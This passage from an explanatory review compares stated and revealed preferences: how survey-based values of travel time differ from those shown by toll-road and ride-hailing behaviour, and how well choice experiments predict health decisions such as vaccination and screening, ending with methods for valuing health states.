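| Road users' choice of departure time | 1 | Values of time fairly close; values of arriving early or late differed considerably |
| Households' choice of alternative-fuel cars | 1 | Survey data alone gave implausible forecasts |
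| Sydney commuters' choice of transport | 1 | Mixed: close for cars, too high for public transport |
| Evacuation on foot | 2 | No significant bias |

Seven of the eleven studies that found bias support the claim that people understate the value of time, and four of those seven use the same two California roads. There is also evidence from outside California. In one of the laboratory experiments, Krčál and colleagues gave students identical choices about waiting and money, but only some students actually had to wait and received the money. The average stated value was 70% of the revealed one. Because only the consequences differed, this is a cleaner test than any toll-road study, though it concerns students facing an unexpected wait in a laboratory.

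The two studies without significant bias are also the only two that did not involve money. Participants chose which way to leave a building or space on foot, and the researchers compared their choices from pictures and descriptions with their movements in an experiment. The weights differed in scale but otherwise agreed well. These studies can't produce a value of time in dollars, so they don't contradict the others. They suggest that the bias comes more from how people trade money against time on paper than from difficulty imagining a route. This evidence is weak because both studies use the same experiment and come from the review's lead author and a colleague.

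Comparing stated and revealed values can mislead when the studies cover different people and trips. *Meta-Analysis of Value of Travel Time Savings* (Kato, Tanishita and Matsuzaki, 2010) gathered 261 values of time in Japan from 68 papers, with data from 1979 to 2003. The average was 57.1 yen a minute in studies of behaviour and 40.6 yen in surveys, so stated values were about 71% as high. But all 15 values for business travel, which averaged 157.7 yen, came from studies of behaviour. Without them, the revealed average falls to about 46 yen and most of the gap disappears.

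Kato and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for trip purpose and many other features, and revealed values were still significantly higher in the ordinary version. Studies that combined both kinds of data had the lowest average, 20.2 yen, but their average should have been in the middle if the type of data were the main influence. The Japanese figures show a difference in the same direction as the Californian ones, but they are poor evidence of its size.

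### Experiments with real prices and waits

Ride-hailing companies can vary both the price and the waiting time at random, which no toll operator in these studies did. Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Time in the United States*, used two experiments that Lyft ran in 13 cities in 2015–16 and 2017. The experiments covered 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million occasions when someone opened the app and saw a price and a waiting time. Some customers got the normal waiting time, and others had to wait at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer. Lyft also randomly varied the multiplier on the basic fare. The researchers looked at who requested a ride.

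A 1% increase in the wait reduced requests by about 0.043%, and a 1% increase in the price reduced them by about 0.59%. To turn these percentages into dollars per hour, one also needs the average price and wait, which UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* gives as $13.83 and 3.08 minutes:

(0.043 ÷ 0.59) × ($13.83 ÷ 3.08 minutes) = $0.33 per minute, or about $19.60 per hour

The published estimate is $19.38 an hour, with a standard error of $1.39, which is far more precise than any estimate from the toll roads. The random variation also solves the main problem on I-15, where tolls were high when the free lanes were slow. Goldszmidt and colleagues mention two studies from about the same time that used market prices and waits for ride-hailing customers in Houston and Prague, but these relied on statistical modelling to separate the effects of price and waiting time.

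The value of time was about 50% higher in rush hour than at other times and 20% higher in city centres than in suburbs. Each minute was also worth more in a long wait than in a short one. Lyft's customers are not typical of all travellers, but reweighting the results to match the American population made no meaningful difference.

The Lyft experiments had no survey arm, so they cannot measure hypothetical bias. They provide only a benchmark, based on time spent waiting rather than driving. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume a minute of waiting is worth the same as a minute in the car, and note that nobody has run an experiment to test this. They suspect their figure is too low for time in a traffic jam, because someone waiting at home for a car can read emails or finish getting ready.

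The Lyft average of $19.38 is in 2015 dollars, while the revealed SR 91 median of $21.46 is in 1999 dollars. American consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between those years, so in 2015 dollars the SR 91 medians are about $30 revealed and $17 stated. The Lyft average is therefore closer to the stated median. The SR 91 figures describe people on a congested road in the morning, though, while Lyft's average includes quiet hours when time was worth less.

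## Why were stated values of travel time lower?

Drivers on the Californian toll roads valued an hour roughly half as highly in surveys as in their lane choices. This is surprising because people asked about groceries or donations usually say they would pay more than they do. Swärdh (2008), in *Hypothetical bias and certainty calibration in a value of time experiment*, suggests why time might be different. Someone buying a steak only has to remember their budget, but someone buying time also has to remember how full their day is. Respondents who forget their budget will overstate the value of time, and those who forget their other commitments will understate it, so the direction of the error depends on which they neglect more.

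### Choices without consequences

Krčál, Staněk and colleagues (2019), in *Real consequences matters*, tested this with 309 students in Brno, in the Czech Republic. At an evening session, the students unexpectedly faced 80 choices between going home on time and staying in the laboratory for money. The waits ranged from 15 to 90 minutes, and the pay rose in small steps from nothing to almost 380 koruna an hour, about four times the wage for unskilled student work. For half the students, the researchers picked one of the choices at random and carried it out. The other half knew they would go home on time whatever they answered. The first group valued an hour at 173 koruna on average and the second at 124, about 30% less.

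Before choosing, the students answered questions about their plans for the evening. In about 30% of cases, waiting would have meant missing a planned activity and having to let somebody know. This kind of clash raised the value of an hour by about 110 koruna when the wait was real, but only by about 60 when it was imaginary. The gap between the two groups was about 80 koruna with a clash and 30 without one. Krčál and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the students with clashes. By these figures, however, cases with a clash account for only about half of the overall gap, because cases without one were more than twice as common.

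The researchers think that mentally rearranging an evening takes effort, which people make only when something depends on it. A test in which students matched words to number codes gives this some support. Among students with clashing plans and imaginary waits, those who did better on the test gave values closer to the real group's. But the effect was clear only where the researchers had paid for each correct match, a result based on 31 students. Paying people a fixed fee and asking them to think carefully did not change the gap.

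Two earlier Swedish experiments by Gunnar Isacsson found a larger gap. In the first, as Swärdh describes it, college students at the end of a lecture received either a real or a hypothetical offer of money to stay another 15 minutes and fill in a questionnaire. Students with a real offer valued their time about twice as highly, on average, as those with a hypothetical one. Raising the pay did not lead more students to accept the real offer, which is what one would expect if some were free and others had commitments elsewhere. When Isacsson controlled for these commitments, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

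In the other experiment, students travelling to a lecture in a nearby town chose between a slow, cheap bus and a fast, expensive one. Real choices again implied about twice the value of time as hypothetical ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on schedules, because the students chose their bus a few days ahead and could plan around it. It is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because Isacsson could not assign people to the two groups at random and had to match them on their characteristics.

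Swärdh designed an experiment in which schedules could not matter. He recruited 160 students in Stockholm for exactly one hour and promised them 100 kronor (about €10.50). He then offered to let them leave 45 minutes early if they gave up 10, 30 or 50 kronor. Since they had already set the hour aside, staying did not clash with anything. Of the 75 students with a real offer, 5 accepted, compared with 11 of the 85 with a hypothetical one. If anything, the students with hypothetical offers overstated the value of their time, but with only 16 acceptances the difference could easily be chance.

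*Stated Choices and Simulated Experiences* (Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) came closer to real driving. In Sydney, 74 people made the same five route choices in an online survey and in a driving simulator built from real cars. A motorway took six minutes and cost one to three Australian dollars, while a free urban road took between four and twelve minutes. In the simulator, participants started with A$60, drove the route they had chosen and watched the researchers take the toll out of a jar of coins.

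Participants chose the motorway 36% of the time in the survey and 26% in the simulator. Having to pay made them more reluctant to use a toll road at all, which mostly affects the constant in a choice model. The estimated value of time was higher in the simulator than in the survey, the same direction as on the Californian roads. The difference was not significant, but the sample was small enough to have missed a real one. Participants also faced no risk of being late for work in the simulator.

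Smith and Mansfield, in *Buying Time*, also found no significant difference when they offered 540 people real or hypothetical payment for a second interview. Swärdh objects that the real offer was itself close to hypothetical, because the interview had no fixed date and people who accepted could still back out.

| Experiment | What people traded | Could it clash with plans? | Stated value compared with real one |
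|---|---|---|---|
| Krčál and colleagues | Received money for waiting | Yes | About 30% lower |
| Isacsson, after a lecture | Received money for staying | Yes | About 50% lower |
| Isacsson, buses | Paid more for a faster bus | Less likely | About 50% lower |
| Swärdh | Paid to leave early | No | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Paid tolls for a shorter drive | No | Lower, not significant |
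| Smith and Mansfield | Received money for an interview | No fixed time | No significant difference |

Apart from the buses, clear gaps appear only where the time might already have been taken. The comparison is imperfect because Swärdh's students paid for time, while those in Brno received money for giving it up. But the Brno experiment shows that a lack of consequences is enough to lower stated values. The gap was smaller in Brno than on the toll roads, so something else may have contributed to the gap on the roads.

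### Misjudged time savings

Brownstone and Small proposed that drivers misjudge how much time the express lanes save. Drivers reported savings about twice as large as the actual ones, and an error of that size could explain the whole gap between stated and revealed values even if everyone answered carefully.

Suppose a driver would pay at most $3.33 to use the express lane. She thinks it saves her 20 minutes, but it really saves 10. A researcher who measures the traffic divides her toll by the true saving:

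$3.33 ÷ 10 minutes = $0.333 per minute, or $20 per hour

A questionnaire then asks what she would pay to save 20 minutes. She thinks of the express lane, which she believes saves that much, and again answers $3.33:

$3.33 ÷ 20 minutes = $0.167 per minute, or $10 per hour

The stated value is exactly half the revealed one, although she treated the two situations identically, because her answer gives the value of a minute as she perceives it, while her toll gives the value of a minute on the clock.

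It is hard to show that drivers act on these errors. In *Over-reporting vs. overreacting*, Peer, Knockaert and colleagues (2014) asked commuters how long their morning drive took and compared the answers with the actual times. On average, commuters overstated their travel times by a factor of 1.5. If they exaggerated all routes equally and chose routes based on the exaggerated times, stated values would be about two-thirds of revealed ones. But someone who tells a researcher that a 30-minute drive takes 45 may still choose a route as if it took 30. Peer and colleagues therefore checked whether each driver's reporting error was consistent with their real and hypothetical choices. According to Krčál and colleagues, who included Peer, the study could not confirm the misperception hypothesis.

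The experiment in Brno supports the same conclusion. Both groups read the same waiting times on a screen, so neither could have misperceived them more than the other, but the gap still appeared. Misperception may still add to the gap on real roads, where drivers have to estimate the time saved themselves.

### Paying to be on time

A driver who is about to miss a meeting may pay several dollars to save a few minutes, and would pay about the same whether she needed three minutes or six. Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020), in *The Value of Urgency*, looked for such payments in toll records from a 10.5-mile stretch of Interstate 10 in Los Angeles. Tolls there change every five minutes, and drivers choose how many of the five segments to use. The records follow the same accounts over ten months of 2013, and the main estimates use 9,054 accounts that appeared at least five times on weekday mornings.

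The average toll was $3.73 and the average saving was 4.30 minutes. If drivers were paying only for minutes, their time would be very valuable:

$3.73 ÷ 4.30 minutes = $0.87 per minute, or about $52 per hour

For the tenth of trips with the smallest savings, the same calculation gives about $320 an hour. Yet the cars most often registered to the lane's users were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys. Bento and colleagues concluded that much of the toll did not depend on the number of minutes. They estimated, for each account, a fixed amount per trip plus an amount for each minute saved and for greater reliability. The fixed amount, which they call the *value of urgency*, averaged $3.24. Taking it out changes the picture completely:

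($3.73 − $3.24) ÷ 4.30 minutes = $0.11 per minute, or about $7 per hour

The paper estimates the value of time at $8.19 an hour, slightly more than this subtraction gives. At that rate, 4.30 minutes are worth 59 cents. The extra reliability is worth about 18 cents. Adding urgency brings the total to about $4.00, which is 27 cents more than the average toll. The mismatch probably arises because the estimates are averages over drivers and the toll is an average over trips. This mismatch also explains why the paper gives urgency's share as 87% in one place and up to 81% in another. On either calculation, most of the apparent $52 an hour has little to do with the length of the time saving.

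It is harder to establish whether the fixed amount reflects urgency. The timing is consistent with it, since use of the lanes rises 10 to 15 minutes before 7:00, 8:00 and 8:30, when many people have to be at work, and falls straight afterwards. The estimated fixed amount also drops after 8:00. But drivers might be paying for a smoother or safer drive, which they would value however few minutes it saved. To allow for this, Bento and colleagues compared weekday mornings with weekends, when fewer people should be in a hurry. The fixed amount was $2.44 higher on weekdays. They treat this as a lower bound on the value of urgency, since some people are in a hurry at weekends too.

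Overestimating the time saved is unlikely to explain why drivers paid the fixed amount. From October 2013, signs at the entrances showed how many minutes the express lanes would save. If overestimates were the reason, the fixed amount should have fallen, but it averaged $3.62 in the period with signs. At $8.19 an hour, drivers would have to overestimate every saving by about 24 minutes to account for a payment of $3.24, which is hard to believe when the average saving was about four minutes. Doubling every saving, as in the example of the driver who mistook 10 minutes for 20, did not reduce the fixed amount either.

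Urgency could widen the gap between surveys and behaviour. Questionnaires tend to ask about an ordinary day, when commuters are not running late, whereas toll records include the mornings when they are. Bento and colleagues make this argument against using surveys to value express lanes, and suggest that urgency may also have raised the value of time in the Lyft experiments.

Urgency explains the gap on SR 91 less convincingly, because most people in the mail survey used the same lanes all week and so were not deciding each morning whether they were late. The choice models for SR 91 also include a constant, which would absorb a fixed payment for being on time, whereas dividing the toll by the minutes saved counts that payment as part of the value of time. Urgency would inflate the revealed value of time in such a model only if people were in more of a hurry when the time savings were greater,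 for instance at the height of rush hour. When Small and colleagues allowed the preference for the toll lanes to differ between 7 and 8 a.m., the revealed value went up.

The Los Angeles estimates also cover only drivers who paid the toll. The toll records omit drivers who were just as late but stayed in the free lanes, so $3.24 does not represent the value of urgency to commuters in general.

### Plans that fail in practice

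People are often in a hurry because their plans went wrong. Suppose a commuter plans to leave at 6:30 and use the free lanes, but leaves at 6:50 and pays the toll. If she fills in a questionnaire the evening before, she answers as if she will leave on time. Her answer accurately describes her intentions, but it implies a lower value of time than the toll record of what she did. Brownstone and Small raised this possibility for the Californian roads.

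The Los Angeles data are compatible with this explanation. The drivers who paid most per minute used the lanes only about nine times a month. If they really valued their time at hundreds of dollars an hour, they would pay on nearly every commute. Occasional use fits better with people who sometimes run late. But the records don't include what drivers had planned, so there is no way to tell whether a driver had overslept or had an unusually important appointment.

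The experiments show that a gap can arise without failed plans. In Brno, students chose shortly before the wait began, so their intentions had no time to weaken. Isacsson's bus passengers committed themselves days ahead, so their real choice was itself a plan, and it still implied twice the value of time that hypothetical choices did. The steady habits of drivers on SR 91 also make it unlikely that their plans failed only on some mornings. Those habits would fit plans that fail every morning, though, since a commuter could intend to leave earlier every day and still end up paying the toll.

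This explanation affects which figure to trust. If a driver regrets paying, her survey answer may be a better guide to what she wants than her behaviour, but if she had forgotten how hard it is to get children out of the house when she answered the survey, her behaviour is the better guide.

### Survey design

The way a survey presents the choice can also lower the stated value of time. Many surveys build the options around a trip the respondent recently made. *Between Mode Differences in the Value of Travel Time*, for example, treats that trip as the respondent's *reference point*, the situation from which people judge changes as gains or losses. People usually dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so their answers depend on whether a change is a gain or a loss.

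In an invented example, a driver values an hour at $12 and weighs losses of both time and money 1.5 times as heavily as gains.

- Paying to save an hour means losing money and gaining time. She would pay at most $12 ÷ 1.5 = $8.
- Accepting an extra hour means losing time and gaining money. She would want at least $12 × 1.5 = $18.
- Choosing between a gain of time and a gain of money, or between a loss of time and a loss of money, gives $12, because the extra weight cancels out.

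One driver with unchanging tastes has therefore produced three values of time. De Borger and Fosgerau (2007), in *The Trade-off between money and time*, modelled how answers to these four kinds of question should be related if people judge changes from a reference point. Their model can recover the underlying value, $12 in this example, from those answers.

This could explain the toll-road gap only if people had different reference points on the road and on the questionnaire. A commuter who pays the toll every day may think of it as a normal expense and the slow lanes as a loss of time, but see the toll on a questionnaire as a new cost. As Fayyaz and colleagues point out, the SR 91 questionnaire did not build its scenarios around each driver's own trip, although it did group people by journey length. Respondents may therefore have had no clear reference point.

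Tying questions to a familiar situation helped in the Australian study of commuters but not in the laboratory experiments by Hultkrantz and Savsin. In those experiments, people showed no bias when deciding about a 15-minute task to be done immediately, but there was indirect evidence of bias when the task was to be done later. Krčál and colleagues suspect that 15 minutes is too short to upset many plans. But Isacsson found a large gap with the same 15 minutes, so the short duration can't be the whole explanation.

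The range of prices also matters, because if the highest price is too low, researchers can't tell how much more some people would have paid or demanded. This happened even in Brno, where the list went up to four times the student wage. Students turned down the highest offer on 89 of the 1,236 price lists, and 69 of these refusals came from the group with real waits. The researchers assigned these students a value one step above the top of the list, which probably understated what a real hour was worth to them. A statistical correction barely changed the results, but a questionnaire with a narrower range could understate values much more.

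In the Sydney simulator, the motorway always had a toll of at least one dollar. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that this made it hard to separate people's dislike of toll roads from their dislike of each extra dollar, and recommend including a toll-free motorway in future. Overestimating the dislike of each extra dollar would make the estimated value of time too low, and underestimating it would make the value too high.

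Hess, Daly and Borjesson (2020) found signs that very simple surveys, which offer only a trade-off between time and cost, give significantly different values from surveys with more features. They exclude the choice between a free road and a faster toll road from this criticism, because drivers face that trade-off in real life. The SR 91 questionnaire included the chance of a delay as well as time and cost.

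Questionnaire design may well explain part of the gap on the toll roads, where the questionnaires differed from the real choices in many ways, but it can't explain the gap in Brno, where both groups saw the same lists.

### What a toll payment can mean

Three drivers might each pay a $3.73 toll and save 4.30 minutes. One values her time at more than $52 an hour. Another is late for a job interview and on most days would pay no more than 60 cents. The third believes the toll lane saves him 15 minutes. Their toll records are identical, so a researcher who divides the toll by the minutes saved will give all three the same value of time.

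This may not matter for predicting next month's revenue, as long as people keep being late and mistaken at the same rate. It matters for a planner considering widening the free lanes to save everyone four minutes a day. The first driver would gain at least $3.73 a day. The second would gain that much on the day of the interview and far less on other days. The third driver's gain depends on whether he knows how long his drive takes.

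Researchers therefore need a model to get a value of time from behaviour, as they do with survey answers. The model has to include, or make assumptions about, when drivers needed to arrive, how much time they thought they would save and what else they liked about the lane. Toll records contain none of this. Asking drivers is still the most direct way to find out, but Bento and colleagues had to infer it from the time of day, weekend trips and the installation of a sign.

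## Do people make the health choices they say they would make?

The travel-time studies mostly tested how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. Health researchers more often need to predict how many people will choose an option, such as the share of parents who will accept a new vaccine. They can check these predictions person by person, because medical records show what each respondent later did. They can't do this for most of the values that people place on states of health, such as living in chronic pain.

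### Predicting one parent's decision

The Dutch study of hepatitis B vaccination by Lambooij and colleagues shows how the comparison works.

1. The researchers counted a parent's answer as a refusal if the parent rated the certainty of vaccinating below six on a ten-point scale.
2. From the answers of 896 parents, they estimated the average weight on each feature and how much some of the weights varied. They then used each parent's own answers to estimate a personal constant and personal weights.
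3. They described a realistic offer in the terms of the model. Parents would know the risk of infection, for example, and all their friends would be vaccinating, but they would also have heard a story about a child who ended up in hospital.
4. They calculated the utility of this offer for each parent. Refusing had a utility of zero, so they predicted that a parent would accept if the offer scored above zero.
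5. Two and a half months after sending the real offer, they compared each prediction with the vaccination register.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to accept | 191 | 33 | 224 |
| Predicted to refuse | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 208 | 39 | 247 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted, here 191 of 208, or 92%. *Specificity* is the share of actual refusals that it predicted, here 6 of 39, or 15%. Both terms come from medical testing, where a good test detects most people who are ill and clears most who are not.

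The model correctly predicted the decisions of 197 parents, or 80%. Simply predicting that every parent would accept would have been correct for 208, or 84%. Lambooij and colleagues recommend repeating the study with a decision on which people are more evenly divided. They also suspect that their offer deterred some parents, because the ethics board required it to stress that insurance would cover any harm from the study.

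### What the pooled studies found

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined this study with five others, on subjects such as sleep apnoea, tuberculosis and chlamydia screening. The models predicted acceptance for 88% of the people who accepted (a pooled sensitivity of 88%), but also for 66% of those who refused (a pooled specificity of 34%). The area under the curve, a measure of how well predictions separate two groups, was 0.60, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

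The six studies contain 844 predictions, of which 636 were correct. Predicting that everyone would accept would again have been slightly more accurate, since 638 people accepted.

High uptake hides this weakness. Suppose 100 people get an offer and half of them accept. With the 2018 figures, the number predicted to accept is:

50 × 0.88 + 50 × 0.66 = 44 + 33 = 77

A health service relying on this count would prepare for 77 people, but only 50 would accept. Quaife and colleagues conclude that predictions of acceptance are more reliable than predictions of refusal, but in this example the opposite is true. Of the 77 people predicted to accept, 44 do (57%), while 17 of the 23 predicted to refuse do (74%). Sensitivity measures how many of the people who accepted were predicted to accept, but the chance that a prediction of acceptance is right also depends on how many people accept overall.

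One of the six studies offered people health checks in Scottish pharmacies, and about a quarter took one. By Quaife and colleagues' count, the predictions had a sensitivity of 88%, meaning they identified 88% of the people who had the check. But only 30 of the 88 people predicted to have the check had it. Of the 40 predicted not to have it, 36 didn't.

Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, updated the analysis with ten studies. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 89%, but specificity rose to 52% and the area under the curve to 0.81. With half of 100 people accepting, the predicted number falls to about 69:

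50 × 0.89 + 50 × 0.48 = 44.5 + 24 = 68.5

The next table repeats both calculations for other levels of uptake.

| True uptake | Predicted uptake, 2018 figures | Correct among those predicted to accept, 2018 | Correct among those predicted to refuse, 2018 | Predicted uptake, 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72% | 31% | 89% | 58% |
| 50% | 77% | 57% | 74% | 69% |
| 75% | 83% | 80% | 49% | 79% |
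| 90% | 86% | 92% | 24% | 85% |

The predictions are far too high when few people accept and slightly too low when nearly everyone does. In the chlamydia study, 96% of the women had the test, but the model predicted 81%. The table probably exaggerates the errors at low uptake, because it uses the same sensitivity and specificity at every level of uptake. If a vaccine is unpopular because it has bad side effects, a survey that describes those side effects should predict more refusals.

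The improvement since 2018 is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the new specificity runs from 32% to 72%, and estimates from individual studies range from 6% to 94%. Three of the ten studies come from one Dutch team, and without them sensitivity is 85% and specificity 39%, close to the old figures. The two reviews also counted some of the same data differently. For one treatment in the sleep apnoea study, Quaife and colleagues counted three people who did not choose it and Zhang and colleagues counted 81, which raised the specificity from 33% to 63%.

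Zhang and colleagues looked for features that explain the variation. Sensitivity was higher for prevention, such as vaccines and screening, than for treatment. Specificity was higher when the survey took place in a clinic, perhaps because the decision felt more real there. It was also higher with one type of statistical model, but only the Dutch team had used that model, so something else about their studies could explain the difference. Results did not differ significantly between actions people took once and those they had to keep up for months, though the studies generally did not follow people long enough to see them give up.

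Most of the studies also lost many respondents before comparing their stated and actual choices. Lambooij and colleagues could follow only 27% of their respondents, and this group was better educated and keener on vaccination than the rest. Quaife and colleagues found higher specificity in studies that followed a larger share of respondents.

### Flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening

In *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues surveyed 1,261 people aged 60 or over about flu vaccination and 1,219 people aged 55 to 75 about bowel cancer screening. Each person made 16 choices between invented vaccines or screening programmes. Partway through, they also read a description of the real Dutch programme and said whether they would take part. The researchers used the 16 choices to predict that answer.

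They tried four models, each adding something to the one before. These are the results for 418 people who chose between two vaccines and no vaccine:

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | 51.5% |
| Scale differs between people | 49.9% |
| Attitudes, past vaccination and other characteristics affect the weights | 81.7% |
| Each person also has their own constant for refusing | 93.6% |

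The simplest model was fairly good at predicting the total. It forecast that 56.8% would choose vaccination, and 61.2% did. But it gave everyone the same 56.8% chance, so it couldn't distinguish likely refusers from anyone else. The researchers scored each model by the average probability it had given to what people chose, and the score of 51.5% follows directly from the two totals:

0.612 × 0.568 + 0.388 × 0.432 = 0.515

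The big improvements came from information about the person, not the vaccine. In the best model, a flu vaccination the year before had a weight of −9.0 on refusing, while a 100-in-a-million risk of serious side effects had a weight of only −0.6 on accepting. So the survey predicted well partly because it asked people about their past behaviour.

The benchmark in this study was also hypothetical. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues acknowledge this and call their test a minimum requirement, because a model that can't predict another survey answer is unlikely to predict behaviour. Zhang and colleagues still pooled the results with those of studies that checked what people did.

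The team then compared predicted flu vaccination with actual uptake in *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues, 2020). Their models correctly predicted 91% of the choices of 377 people. Zhang and colleagues count 101 of the 133 refusers as correctly identified, a specificity of 76%. This is good evidence that a survey can predict refusals, at least for a decision that people face every year. Behaviour differed from stated choice for 49 of the 377, and the researchers interviewed people from this group. The reasons for the difference included a lack of support from others, practical barriers and failing to plan. The researchers think that goals, religion and social norms are more likely to stop people than the vaccine features listed in the survey.

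Predictions were less accurate for bowel cancer screening. *Saying yes, doing no?* (Huls, 2022) compared stated and actual screening choices. Zhang and colleagues give the counts for the published version, which covered 568 people. The model identified only 3 of the 48 who refused screening. The team's best model in the 2019 study, where people refused only in a survey answer, identified 25 of 33. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the later model had no personal constant for refusing, but it is a reason to doubt that a model that predicts survey answers well will also predict behaviour well.

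### Stated and actual payments

Some surveys ask people directly whether they would pay for something, or how much, instead of having them choose between options. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) collected 159 comparisons between such answers and actual payments. Thirty-six concerned health, mostly preventive products such as treated mosquito nets.

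In comparisons of average amounts, people said they would pay 3.2 times as much as they actually paid, with individual ratios ranging from 0.7 to 11.8. A pooled estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise comparisons, is lower, at 1.79. In comparisons of the share of people willing to pay, the odds of saying yes were 2.37 times the odds of paying. At that ratio, if half of a group would buy a mosquito net, about 70% would say they would.

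These figures cover all fields, not just health. Kanya and colleagues also warn that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in other ways, so the lack of consequences may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is in the opposite direction from the one on the Californian toll roads, where people understated what they would pay to save time.

### How a survey can be unbiased and still miss refusals

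Haghani and colleagues classed seven of the ten health experiments in their review as showing little or no bias. Two of those seven are also among the six that Quaife and colleagues pooled, and both had poor specificity. One correctly predicted the choices of only 21 of the 51 people who did not take preventive treatment for tuberculosis, and the other correctly predicted the choices of only 4 of the 13 who declined a lifestyle programme for diabetes.

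Low specificity can occur without hypothetical bias, so these findings may not conflict. Suppose 1,000 people are offered the same vaccine and a survey has measured every weight and constant perfectly. If the utility of accepting is 1 higher than that of refusing for everyone, the logit formula gives each person a 73% chance of accepting. About 730 people accept, as the model predicts. But to calculate sensitivity and specificity, the researcher has to turn each probability into a yes or a no. Yes is the better guess for everyone, so the researcher predicts 1,000 acceptances. Sensitivity is then 100% and specificity is zero, even though the survey is unbiased.

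Hypothetical bias can make forecasts worse. If people are more willing to say yes in a survey than in a clinic, the estimated utility of accepting might be 2 instead of 1, which would raise the forecast acceptance rate from 73% to 88%. The exchange rate between, say, protection and side effects would stay the same, because the error is all in the constant.

Researchers can tell the two problems apart by averaging the probabilities instead of counting yeses. When Lambooij and colleagues did both, counting predicted 91% uptake and averaging predicted 76%, while actual uptake was 84%. The 76% estimate covers all respondents, including those who were less keen on vaccination and dropped out, and its confidence interval runs from 44% to 94%. But it doesn't suggest that parents exaggerated their willingness to vaccinate. In a study of childbirth in rural Tanzania, researchers forecast that 57%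 of women would give birth at home, and 61% did.

Accurate preference weights are useful even when nobody can predict who will refuse treatment. In a simplified example from Huls, patients choose between Treatment A, Treatment B and no treatment. The treatments differ in the years of life they add, their side effects and whether they are pills or injections. Choices between A and B show how many side effects people would accept for extra years of life. Someone who would never take either treatment adds little information about that trade-off but matters a great deal for forecasting uptake.

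Mark and Swait (2004) studied how doctors weigh the attributes of alcoholism drugs against each other in *Using stated preference and revealed preference modeling to evaluate prescribing decisions*. They estimated the revealed weights by relating doctors' views of existing drugs to how often the doctors prescribed them. *Using Stated Preference Modeling to Forecast the Effect of Medication Attributes* describes a stated preference survey in which 1,388 addiction specialists each considered four scenarios and chose one of two imaginary drugs or neither. A 1% improvement in a drug's efficacy raised predicted prescribing by 1.35% or 1.65%, depending on the measure of efficacy.

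Mark and Swait compared doctors' stated weights from a survey with the weights revealed by their prescriptions. The two sets differed only in scale, so doctors traded efficacy against side effects at about the same rate in the survey as in practice. This does not show that the survey could have identified the doctors who never prescribed such drugs. The prescriptions also could not test every weight, because some features hardly varied among the drugs on the market.

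The weights are not always right, though. None of the 14 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked exchange rates against behaviour, but one suggests a large error. In that study, Dutch patients said which hospital they would choose for an operation, with no option to refuse, so excessive willingness to opt in can't explain the prediction errors. The model predicted that 54% of cataract patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, and 34% did. For breast cancer surgery, it predicted 59%, and 22% did. Most of the breast cancer patients went to hospitals labelled as nearby. Patients may have cared less about quality, relative to distance, than they said, or the survey may have left out something important, such as other people's advice. Zhang and colleagues mention a planned survey on prostate cancer treatment that researchers abandoned at the testing stage because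 doctors and partners influenced patients' choices too much to ignore.

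## What can the values placed on health states be checked against?

Researchers could use a national register to check whether Dutch parents who said they would vaccinate a baby did so. Health services also rely on survey answers that no register can confirm. For example, to choose between paying for hip operations and antidepressants, they need to compare how bad it is to have trouble walking with how bad it is to be depressed.

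The usual unit for this is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight for the quality of health in it. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead a weight of 0. Ten years with a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. A treatment that raises the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for those ten years gains two QALYs. Agencies in the UK, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand use QALYs to assess treatments, according to *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited* (Henstock, Wong and colleagues, 2022).

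Patients usually describe their health on a questionnaire, most often the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels of severity for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible health states. A *value set* assigns a weight to each state.

### Four ways to ask

To produce a value set for England, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, interviewed 996 members of the public. They mainly used the *time trade-off*. Each person imagined living for ten years in a given state and then dying, and compared this with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varied the length of the healthy life until the two seemed about equally good. If someone thinks five healthy years are as good as ten years in the state, its weight is:

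5 ÷ 10 = 0.5

People consider some states worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer put ten healthy years in front of the ten bad ones and again asked how short a healthy life would be just as good. Someone who answers five years would give up five healthy years to avoid the bad ones, so the weight is:

(5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5

The *standard gamble* replaces the shorter life with a risk of death. The person can stay in the state for certain or take a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. The interviewer varies the chance of success, p, until the person can't decide. At that point the two options should be worth the same number of QALYs. For T years of life:

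weight × T = p × (1 × T) + (1 − p) × 0

T cancels, so the weight equals p. Someone who can't decide whether to take a treatment with an 80% chance of success gives the state a weight of 0.8.

A *rating scale* is simpler. People mark how good a health state is on a line between the worst and best outcomes. Economists generally prefer the other methods because a rating scale doesn't require people to give anything up.

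In a choice experiment, people see two health states and say which is better. Devlin and colleagues included seven such pairs in each interview. The pairs didn't mention death or how long the states lasted, so the answers could show how far apart the states were but not where 0 and 1 belonged on the scale. The researchers fitted one model to these answers and the time trade-off answers together, using the time trade-offs to place 0 and 1.

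### Why the answers differ

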